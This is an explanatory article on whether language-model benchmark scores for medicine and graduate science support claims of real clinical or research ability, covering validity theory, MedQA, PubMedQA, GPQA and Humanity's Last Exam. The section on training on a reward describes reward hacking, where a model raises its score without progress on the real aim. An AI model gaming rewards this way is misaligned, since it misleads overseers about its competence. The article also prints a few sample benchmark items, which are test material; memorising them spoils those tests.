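# The validity of language-model benchmarks for clinical and scientific reasoning

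## What a benchmark score is and what makes it valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look like exams. Developers report how a new model does on medical licensing questions, on graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and on open questions whose answers a grader checks against a list that experts wrote. Hospitals, laboratories and regulators may read the scores as evidence that the model can reason about a patient or be useful in research. Whether the scores support that reading is a question of validity. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have argued since the 1950s about how to justify tests of things nobody can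 observe directly, such as personality.

### Items, answer keys and accuracy

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. On a multiple-choice item, the model picks one of several options, and a program compares the pick with the answer key, the list of answers counted as correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's pick matches the key. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQA, one of the first medical benchmarks for language models, as a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination.

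The chance level on such a test is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four options and 20% with five. Guessing makes low scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answer to a fraction p of four-option items and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing one item in five. Accuracy also misleads when one answer is far more common than the other. McKinney and colleagues describe a model that must say whether a medical note documents a condition. If 5% of notes do, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case.

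In open items, the model writes its own answer rather than choosing from options. When the answer is a number or a few words, a program can still compare it with a key. Longer answers, such as advice to a worried parent, can be right in many ways, so a person or another model marks them, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted statements that a good answer should satisfy. Open items are closer to how people use these systems, but marking them can introduce errors.

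A benchmark's questions are also only a sample of those that could have been asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain, with a standard error of roughly the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. At 80% accuracy on 200 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 points either way. NIST tested 22 models and found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized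 accuracy. A leaderboard that ranks one model in such a pair above the other is correct for the benchmark's questions, but the ranking may not hold for similar questions.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together are sufficient for generalizing from a benchmark's sample of items to the wider population. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. Meeting these conditions supports conclusions only about similar questions, while most people who quote a benchmark score want to draw broader ones.

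### Kinds of validity, with a driving test

A construct is the ability that a test's makers want to measure, such as clinical reasoning or mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height: researchers can measure a person's height directly with a tape, but they can only infer a construct from how a person or model performs.

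The written test for learner drivers illustrates three distinct properties of a test. Reliability of scoring is how consistently repeated or independent marking gives the same score. Multiple-choice scoring is nearly always reliable, since two clerks marking the same answer sheet will usually reach the same total. Content validity is how well the items represent the work the test is meant to assess. A test with thirty questions on parking and none on right of way would have little content validity, even if the clerks marked it carefully. Predictive validity is how well scores predict results outside the test, in this case whether people who do well go on to have fewer crashes.

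Construct validity, the broadest of these notions, is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. This includes evidence about content and prediction, as well as comparisons with other tests. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If the written driving test mostly separated fast readers from slow ones, comparing its scores with those on a reading test would show this.

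Researchers have looked for these links in real driving tests, with mixed results. *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* examined US states between 1986 and 2011 and found no evidence that a compulsory knowledge test at licence renewal reduced fatal crashes beyond the effect of making drivers renew in person. Only four states had such a rule. A null result for a policy is also weaker evidence than a comparison of individual scores with individual crashes. Queensland's hazard perception test, in which new drivers respond to video of traffic, allowed that comparison. Horswill, Hill and Wetton found in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that drivers who failed were 25% more likely to have a crash while driving in the following year (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%), after adjusting for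 age, sex and time on the road. The link is real but modest, even though this test resembles driving much more than a written test does.

A test can help predict outcomes even when its reliability is low. Reliability here means consistency across items, which is related to agreement between markers. *VicRoads hazard perception test can it predict accidents* reports that scores on a hazard perception test in the Australian state of Victoria had low reliability, partly because the test was short and partly because responses to some items were out of line with the rest. The scores still helped to identify novice drivers who had fatal or serious crashes. The written test could easily be the reverse case, marked flawlessly but with no useful predictive value.

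### Validity belongs to an interpretation

A driver's test score of 45 out of 50 can be interpreted in at least two ways, as evidence that the person knows the traffic rules or as evidence that the person will drive safely. Good evidence for the first interpretation provides little support for the second. For this reason, the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) calls it incorrect to use the phrase "the validity of the test" without qualification. Validity applies to an interpretation of the scores for a given use, and each new interpretation needs its own support. The *Standards* also avoids the terms "content validity" and "predictive validity", and instead treats validity as a single concept supported by different types of evidence. Most writers on AI still use the older terms.

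Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself. In their view, a test is valid if differences in the construct cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts compatible, because the causal account describes what validity is and the other describes how anyone could know about it. The latter matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a score.

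Language-model benchmark scores are commonly taken to measure more than they do. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST research blog post, point out that claims about "mathematical reasoning" often rest only on accuracy at answering maths problems. Exams designed for people raise a further problem, because they rely on assumptions about the candidates. A written driving test does not need to cover everything a driver needs, because examiners can assume that candidates can see, have ridden in cars since childhood, and must still pass a road test. They cannot assume any of this about a model, so evidence that an exam is valid for people does not automatically show that it is valid for models.

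### From a score to a claim of reliability

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. Validating the inference means making A explicit and then looking for evidence against it. For the claim that a high-scoring model will do reliable work with patients or in research, A consists of five premises.

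1. The marking is right. Experts who reread the items and find wrong or ambiguous answers in the key supply evidence against this, and so do two graders who reach different verdicts on the same answer. Famous benchmarks have such faults. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that helped to set off the deep-learning boom, attaches one label to each picture, though by an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels.

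2. The items represent the work. To check this, one needs a description of the job: which tasks clinicians or scientists perform, how often, and with what information in hand. Whole classes of task that never appear among the items count against the premise. A set of items that somebody chose because they were easy to get is at least a reason for suspicion.

3. Right answers come from the reasoning named. A model may pick the correct diagnosis because it reasoned from the symptoms, because the wording of the options gave it away, or because the question was in its training data, and each route earns the same point. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in the training data, therefore undermines the premise. So does a fall in the score after changes that leave the reasoning untouched, such as a new order of options.

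4. That competence carries over to practice. Only results from outside the test can settle this. It would count against the premise if models with higher scores did no better with real patients or real experiments, or if people with a high-scoring model at hand did no better than people without one.

5. The link survives training on the score. Suppose that scores do forecast results among models that nobody trained for the test. A developer who then trains a model to raise its score can break the connection, much as a learner can by memorising the published question bank. In human testing the nearest thing is coaching, which NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, defines as short-term instruction before a test with the primary purpose of improving scores. The telling evidence would be a model whose score climbs under such training while its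 results elsewhere stay flat or get worse.

The psychometrician Michael Kane compared the steps of an argument like this to the spans of a bridge, and Freiesleben and Zezulka use the same comparison to show that the inference can fail if one step does, even when the others hold. Strong evidence for one premise cannot make up for a gap in another. Even moderate doubts add up. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59%.

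When a premise fails, the score may still support a more modest claim. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how often a model will be wrong. Rankings are enough for engineers who want to track progress, but a hospital also needs the error rate, because the best of ten models may still be wrong too often to use.

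### Training on a reward

The fifth premise matters because developers now train models directly on scores, by reinforcement learning. Given a question x, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and the training program samples several answers according to those probabilities. A reward function assigns each sampled answer a number, r(x, y). The program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average reward more likely and answers with below-average reward less likely, and repeats the cycle over many questions. If all goes well, the expected reward rises, but r is the procedure's only information about what a good answer is.

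The reward is always a proxy for the real aim. Developers want patients to recover and hypotheses to hold up, but those outcomes take months and depend on much besides the answer, while training requires quick scores for a very large number of answers. So developers reward something they can compute from the text, either a match with an answer key, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or a model grader's verdict on a rubric. Such a reward matches the aim in most of the cases its designers thought of but not in others. If longer answers happen to satisfy more lines of a checklist, training favours length as readily as it favours better medicine. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in this way without progress towards the real aim.

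A milder form of the same pressure affects which tests evaluators choose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that deciding to automate marking can push evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily score, and so towards proxies for what they wanted to know. The network, made up of ten governments and government bodies, advises evaluators to check automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample.

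### What benchmark papers report about validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how much evidence benchmark developers give for their claims. The study began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the rest and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what its developers wanted to measure, which tasks and scoring they used, and what they concluded.

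| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes items only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Scores by exact match with a key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses a model as grader, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
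| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were of abilities whose meaning is disputed. Almost every article had at least one weakness. The 16% figure for statistics is perhaps the hardest to excuse, because error bars take little work to compute and without them readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

The review makes eight recommendations. Authors should define the ability they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose items that represent the whole range of the task, admit the limits of reused datasets, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim to construct validity. The review illustrates the problem with reuse through AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark built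 from AIME questions cannot be used to predict how a model handles larger numbers, where language models have struggled. Bean and colleagues also discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although models do markedly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. They are less comfortable with treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

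These counts have three limitations. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles, agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the decimals are more precise than the judgements behind them. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist journals, a serious omission in medicine. The reviewers also recorded what authors reported, so a benchmark published without any discussion of validity may still measure what it was meant to, though nobody has shown that it does.

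Official guidance has begun to reflect the review's recommendations, and the 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science repeats several of them almost word for word. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of its own draft guidance, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In medicine, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) that researchers can test construct validity empirically rather than leave it to the judgement of a benchmark's authors. In what they call proof-of-concept experiments, they compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps.

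## What medical exam questions cover and leave out

Claims about a model's clinical ability usually rest on medical exam results. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from exams, while the other 40% used hospital data. Relying on exam scores requires the second premise, that the items represent clinical work, and a single question shows much of what they leave out.

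### One question taken apart

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan et al., 2020) introduced MedQA with this example. A 27-year-old man comes to urgent care after three days of pain on urination. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but he recently had unprotected sex with someone he met on a trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His temperature, blood pressure and pulse are unremarkable, and he has no rash, lesions or tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood, and a culture is negative. The candidate must choose the most likely cause. The correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

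To answer the question, a candidate has to know that white cells with a negative culture suggest an organism that routine cultures miss, and has to set aside the diabetes and the arthritis. But a clinician has already done most of the consultation. They asked about recent travel and got a frank answer, which many patients would not give. They also decided what to examine, ordered the urine tests, and wrote up a short list of mostly relevant findings. The options then cut a long list of possible diagnoses to four, only one of which is a common cause of these symptoms. Gonorrhoea, which a clinician would also want to rule out, is not among them. The item stops at the diagnosis, so the candidate earns the point without choosing a confirmatory test or an antibiotic, or advising the man on what to tell his girlfriend.

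Exam boards have good reasons to write questions this way, since every candidate sees the same facts and one answer is clearly best. But the score then covers only a small part of a doctor's job.

### Three exam sets and their scores

The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions from real and mock US licensing exams, 1,273 of them in the test set. Its developers randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four answer choices. The best system they tried in 2020 scored 36.7%.

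*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for them. It has more questions than MedQA, but they average only about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 117 in MedQA, so most are too short to describe a patient. It also excludes every question that relied on an image or a table, so none require reading an X-ray or heart tracing.

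Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA* from research articles whose titles are questions. They removed the conclusion from each abstract and had annotators label the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". None of the questions involves diagnosing a patient. One title asks whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The abstract reports a rate of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the answer is labelled "yes". The label records what the study concluded, so a model gets no credit for noticing that a study is weak. A program that always answered "yes" would score 55.2% on the labelled questions.

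Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran 14 models on all three sets in September 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical item | Human expert | Best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | A patient's story, then a question on diagnosis or management | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| MedMCQA | A single medical fact | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | Whether an abstract supports its research question | 78.0% | 81.6% |

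The human figures are rough, because the 90% is an average for the exams' "merit candidates" and the 78% comes from a single person. On MedQA, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first, and the confidence intervals of the top four models overlapped. Scores on PubMedQA have improved only slightly since GPT-4 reached 81.2% in 2023.

MedQA is saturated, meaning the best models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped testing new models for its *MedQA* (2026) leaderboard. In the final table, from April 2026, nine models score within half a point of one another, and the leader, at 96.5%, is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Lower down, the test set-up can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on that leaderboard and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test.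 The two tests used different samples of questions, but sampling can't explain a gap of that size. Differences in prompting or in how a program extracted the answers seem more likely causes.

Much of the models' accuracy also depends on seeing the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them, the mean accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on MedQA, MedMCQA and a smaller set of board-preparation cases.

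### Checking an exam against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues call for empirical tests of construct validity and want hospitals to carry them out. A benchmark's developers would state which ability it measures, and hospitals would check that claim against their own records. Each hospital could run the check locally and publish only a validation score, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Model developers could then favour the benchmarks that the most hospitals had validated.

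To show that such checks are feasible, Alaa and colleagues tried one on MedQA. They took questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each to ten progress notes from a large academic medical centre, in which a doctor had listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They then tested seven models on both sets. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA but 28% on the matched cases. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score, 54%, and the highest score on the cases, 48%. Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the two scores as modest, but the correlation across the seven models works out at about −0.06, which is close to zero. Seven models are too few to establish how the scores are related in general, but a hospital that chose among these models by MedQA score would not have picked the one that did best on the clinical cases.

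They also calculated, for each model,

α = P(correct on a matched case | correct on the exam question).

α ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4 to 0.56 for Llama 3. It would be near 1 if a correct exam answer almost always meant a correct clinical one. Alaa and colleagues found that α was only slightly higher than each model's accuracy on all the cases, and concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical one.

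That comparison understates the link, because the overall figure already includes the cases that α covers. It is fairer to compare α with the model's accuracy on the cases whose exam question it got wrong. If a is the model's accuracy on MedQA and r its accuracy on all the cases, that accuracy is (r − aα)/(1 − a), provided that all the figures cover the same questions. For PMY MedLlama, a medical model that led on MedQA with 75%, this gives roughly 9%, against an α of 45%. For Llama 3 it gives 39% against 56%, and for GPT-4 26% against 29%. The gap exceeds 15 points in five of the seven models. A model was therefore usually more likely to succeed on a case if it had answered the matching exam question correctly, even though its total exam score was no guide to how it compared with other models on the cases.

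The experiment has other weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so part of its drop in performance may reflect caution or formatting rather than a lack of knowledge. Two patients whose notes mention the same drug may also present different clinical problems, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may not capture clinical similarity well. Their comparison of content, which does not depend on the matching, found that MedQA has proportionately more about diagnosis and less about treatment than the hospital's notes. The notes also mention far more medical concepts per patient, many of them irrelevant to the decision being made.

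### Exam knowledge as a minimum

One defence of exam benchmarks is that exam knowledge is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. Medical schools don't treat a licensing exam as proof of bedside skill either. Alaa and colleagues describe the US exam as a check of baseline knowledge before someone may practise, and McKinney and colleagues accept that exam benchmarks give an early signal, though not one of clinical readiness. A model that doesn't know how chlamydia affects a urine test will probably mishandle a patient who has it. The gaps within models in the hospital experiment also support this view.

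A low exam score is a good reason to reject a model, but scores are much less useful for choosing among models that pass. All 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored above the 60% pass mark on MedQA, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the pass mark now excludes few models.

A higher score above the minimum also does not reliably mean better clinical work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduced MR-Bench, a test whose tasks include selecting procedures and inferring medications. Several models with further training on medical material, including MedGemma-4B, had made strong gains on exam sets such as MedQA, but did worse on MR-Bench than the general models they were built from.

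### Missing patients and problems

Developers also test models on questions from the public, which might fill some of the gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan et al., 2026), a study by Apple employees, examined six such benchmarks. Two contain search-engine questions, one contains posts to a medical forum, and two contain prompts about sleep and fitness data from wearable devices. The sixth is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of simulated health conversations. The study excluded queries from health professionals, which left 18,707.

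The researchers used GPT-5.2 to code each text query on 16 fields, including the patient's age group, the medical condition, the purpose of the query and its level of risk. They used fixed rules to code the wearable-data prompts. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 4.5 code the HealthBench queries as well, and the two models agreed on 90% of labels (kappa 0.77). Two physicians reviewed the labels on 80 queries and judged 97% of those labels reasonable.

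Only 4.6% of the queries explicitly concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of queries, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Preventive care accounted for 2.7% of queries and 23% of visits, and new symptoms for about 24% of each. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries, and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. Malaria came up 39 times and tuberculosis 25 times. Of the 73 queries that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 were forum posts and 9 came from the HealthBench and wearable-data sets, although a person in crisis is likely to reach a chatbot through conversation.

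The sets may contain more queries from older people than the coding shows, because a query that gives no age is coded as coming from an ordinary adult. Visits to doctors are an imperfect standard of comparison, since people may bring different problems to a chatbot. The researchers also expanded 857 wearable-data cases into 3,271 prompts, about a sixth of the total, and none of these was coded as chronic or preventive care. Without those prompts, the share for chronic disease rises only to 6.7%, so the expansion does not explain the shortfall.

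Rajkomar and colleagues argue that a high average on these sets provides almost no evidence about how well or badly models handle the missing problems, such as adjusting an elderly patient's blood pressure tablets. They do not claim that models do worse on those problems.

### From guideline questions to laboratory reports

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on recall and on tasks closer to clinical practice. Their Med Evidence Bench has 1,536 items at three levels, all written in Chinese by physicians in China.

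| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A stated clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A patient's full laboratory report, with the problem left unstated | 0.182–0.447 |

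It would be easy to read the last row as saying that the best model is right about 45% of patients. The scores don't mean that. At the first level, the benchmark's Evidence Trace Score is ordinary accuracy, and the models got between 311 and 318 questions right. At the other two levels, an automated grader marks each answer against a rubric, and the score is

(points earned on items with no safety-critical error) / (points available on all items).

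An answer that would otherwise earn 6 of 10 points scores 0 if it contains one listed safety-critical error, such as altering a laboratory value. A model can therefore reach a correct conclusion for every patient and still score far below the maximum.

On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of 77% of the points for spotting the relevant information, 37% for applying the right rule to the patient, and only about 16% each for "evidence matching" and for recommending next steps. To earn a point for evidence matching, an answer had to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, most often a Chinese guideline. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice, but they accept that a model could be right about the patient and still lose the evidence-matching points.

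The low score for recommendations is harder to dismiss, because proposing a next step is a large part of what a doctor does with a laboratory report. But some of the loss may come from the scoring. Answers that relied on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit, and longer answers scored higher, by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters in the two models the researchers checked. No physicians took the test, so nobody knows what a competent doctor would score. The size of the drop from 0.99 to 0.45 is therefore hard to interpret. The result does show that a model can recall guidelines almost perfectly and still miss much of what physicians wanted in an answer about a particular patient.

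Rankings also changed between the standardized scenarios and the laboratory reports. OpenEvidence, a search tool built for clinicians, rose from seventh to first, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. The rank correlation between the two levels was 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73), so ten models are too few to tell whether the orderings are unrelated or fairly similar. At the guideline level, only seven questions separated first from last, so ranks there mean almost nothing.

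### When the model must gather the information

Even these laboratory reports arrive complete, whereas in practice someone has to decide which tests to order. Hager and colleagues included that step in a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, which used the records of 2,400 real hospital patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. Each model began with a patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before making a diagnosis. The study tested open models from the Llama 2 generation, which diagnosed less accurately than physicians. The models also had trouble following guidelines and interpreting laboratory results, as Zhao and colleagues note in comparing the study with their own.

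Those models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current systems. Newer models still find some clinical tasks much harder than exams. GPT-5 had the best score on MR-Bench, at 0.641. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four fast models that give a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. The best of them almost always gave the right MedQA option a higher probability than the wrong ones (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). When assigning emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses. Models that write out their reasoning would probably do somewhat better, since those from the same families scored 3 to 5 points higher across 32 other comparisons on text and image tasks.

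In the triage task, though, the model received all its information at the start, so the result does not show whether newer models can collect it. Results from simulated consultations are more encouraging. In a randomized study published in 2025, a Google model questioned patients by text chat across 159 scenarios, and its first-choice diagnosis was correct 78% of the time, against 66% for primary care physicians. The patients were actors, and the physicians were not used to working by text chat.

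## What graduate-level science questions measure, and where their scores stop being informative

As models neared top scores on the medical exams, developers turned to harder questions, many written for people with a doctorate in science. Harder questions distinguish between models for longer, but fewer people can tell whether the answer key is correct, which makes the first premise, that the marking is right, less certain. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the two best-known sets, handled this problem very differently.

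### How GPQA's makers wrote and tested the questions

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. They recruited people who held or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry to write four-option questions in their own subjects. In an essay for NYU, Rein explains that a second specialist in the same field tried to answer each question, the writer could revise it once, and a third specialist then tried it. Three skilled non-experts with advanced training in other fields also attempted each question and could use the web freely.

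The team paid its experts almost $100 an hour on average and offered large bonuses for correct answers. Rein roughly estimated 30 minutes to write a question, 15 for each specialist's attempt and 20 for each non-expert's, or two hours in all, but the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on each question. The set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

The specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The team read their explanations and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The non-experts scored 34%.

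People often attribute GPQA's expert accuracy figures, 65% and 74%, to the wrong set of questions. According to Rein, both figures come from all the questions the team collected, before it removed any. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives them for the main set of 448 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 65% for Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers usually report results on.

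A question enters Diamond only if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear and demonstrable mistake. At most one of the three non-experts may have answered it correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page. This rule guarantees that the original specialists do well on Diamond and the non-experts do badly. A new group of specialists would probably do somewhat worse than the original one, because a few questions will have qualified through lucky guesses. A claim that a model scoring 80% on Diamond has beaten the experts' 65% compares scores on two different sets of questions.

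### What "Google-proof" establishes

After correcting for guessing, a non-expert score of 34% corresponds to knowing the answer to about one question in eight, so half an hour on the web did little to help clever people from other fields.

Non-experts may fail a question even when the answer is on the web, because they may not know which terms to search for or may not understand the right article when they find it. That article may have been in a language model's training data, along with thousands of others on the subject. The non-experts' failure also doesn't show that a question requires long reasoning, because they would fail a question that depended on a single obscure fact too.

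These limits mattered less for GPQA's original purpose, which was research on how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, a problem called scalable oversight. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes several proposed methods, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge or having one model point out flaws in another's answer. To test a method, researchers can ask a non-expert to pick the right answer with a model's help and then compare the choice with the key. The experiment works only if the non-expert can't find the answer alone and the researchers trust the key. GPQA used two kinds of human tester to ensure that its questions met both conditions, and a question can meet them without testing reasoning.

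### Reasoning or rare knowledge

Developers nonetheless came to present GPQA as a reasoning benchmark. The newsletter From the New World objects that the design rules this out, because the questions are meant to be ones that generalists can't solve. The non-experts were doctoral students in other subjects and presumably reason about as well as the specialists, so if they fail where the specialists succeed, it is because they lack the specialists' knowledge.

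One of GPQA's worked examples, which Vals AI reproduces, fits this view. A chemist leaving the laboratory complains that her compounds are "on top of each other", and the candidate must say what she means. She means that the compounds have similar polarities, since chemists use the phrase for substances they can't separate by chromatography. The question is easy for someone who has worked in such a laboratory, but hard to answer confidently by reasoning alone.

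Another worked example supports the opposite view. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele (a gene variant that has an effect only in people with two copies), and the candidate must find the proportion who carry one copy. If the allele's frequency is q, then q² = 1/400 and q = 1/20, so the proportion of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38 in 400. The rule is in any genetics textbook, and the difficulty is in applying it. The specialists' results also suggest that knowledge isn't enough, since they had the right training and still disagreed with the answer key a third of the time, partly because of mistakes they later recognised.

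Better evidence comes from models that can answer with or without "thinking", the developers' term for working at length before answering. A model's training is the same in both modes, so a difference in score should come mostly from the thinking. Vals AI tested several models both ways on Diamond.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 47.7% | 62.4% |
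| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% |

Four of these five models gained between 6 and 23 points, and one lost 5. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning rather than between reasoning and none. Longer reasoning may also help a model recall facts, but gains this large would be surprising on a quiz about rare facts.

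The questions seem to require both knowledge and reasoning, and the overall score doesn't separate the two. The balance may also differ between people and models. A physicist facing a biology question usually lacks the knowledge to answer it, while a model trained on much of the scientific literature is more likely to have the facts but use them incorrectly. If so, Diamond mostly measures specialist knowledge in people but depends much more on reasoning in models, and the human results are a poor guide to what a model's score means.

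### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About three-quarters require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the set appeared. Phan and colleagues wrote that even a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research independently.

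A program tested each question on several leading models before human reviewers saw it. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model failed, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one model succeeded. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose among these, but they did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

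Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to pass this filter than sound ones. When the contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly gives a different answer, the program records a failure, and the question passes. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 3,500 would pass, making up about 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The real share is unknown, and some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, but the bias doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Stronger models increase the bias because they eliminate more of the sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones. GPQA's requirement that non-experts fail has the same bias, but at least one specialist also had to arrive at the writer's answer.

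FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using one of its agents and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

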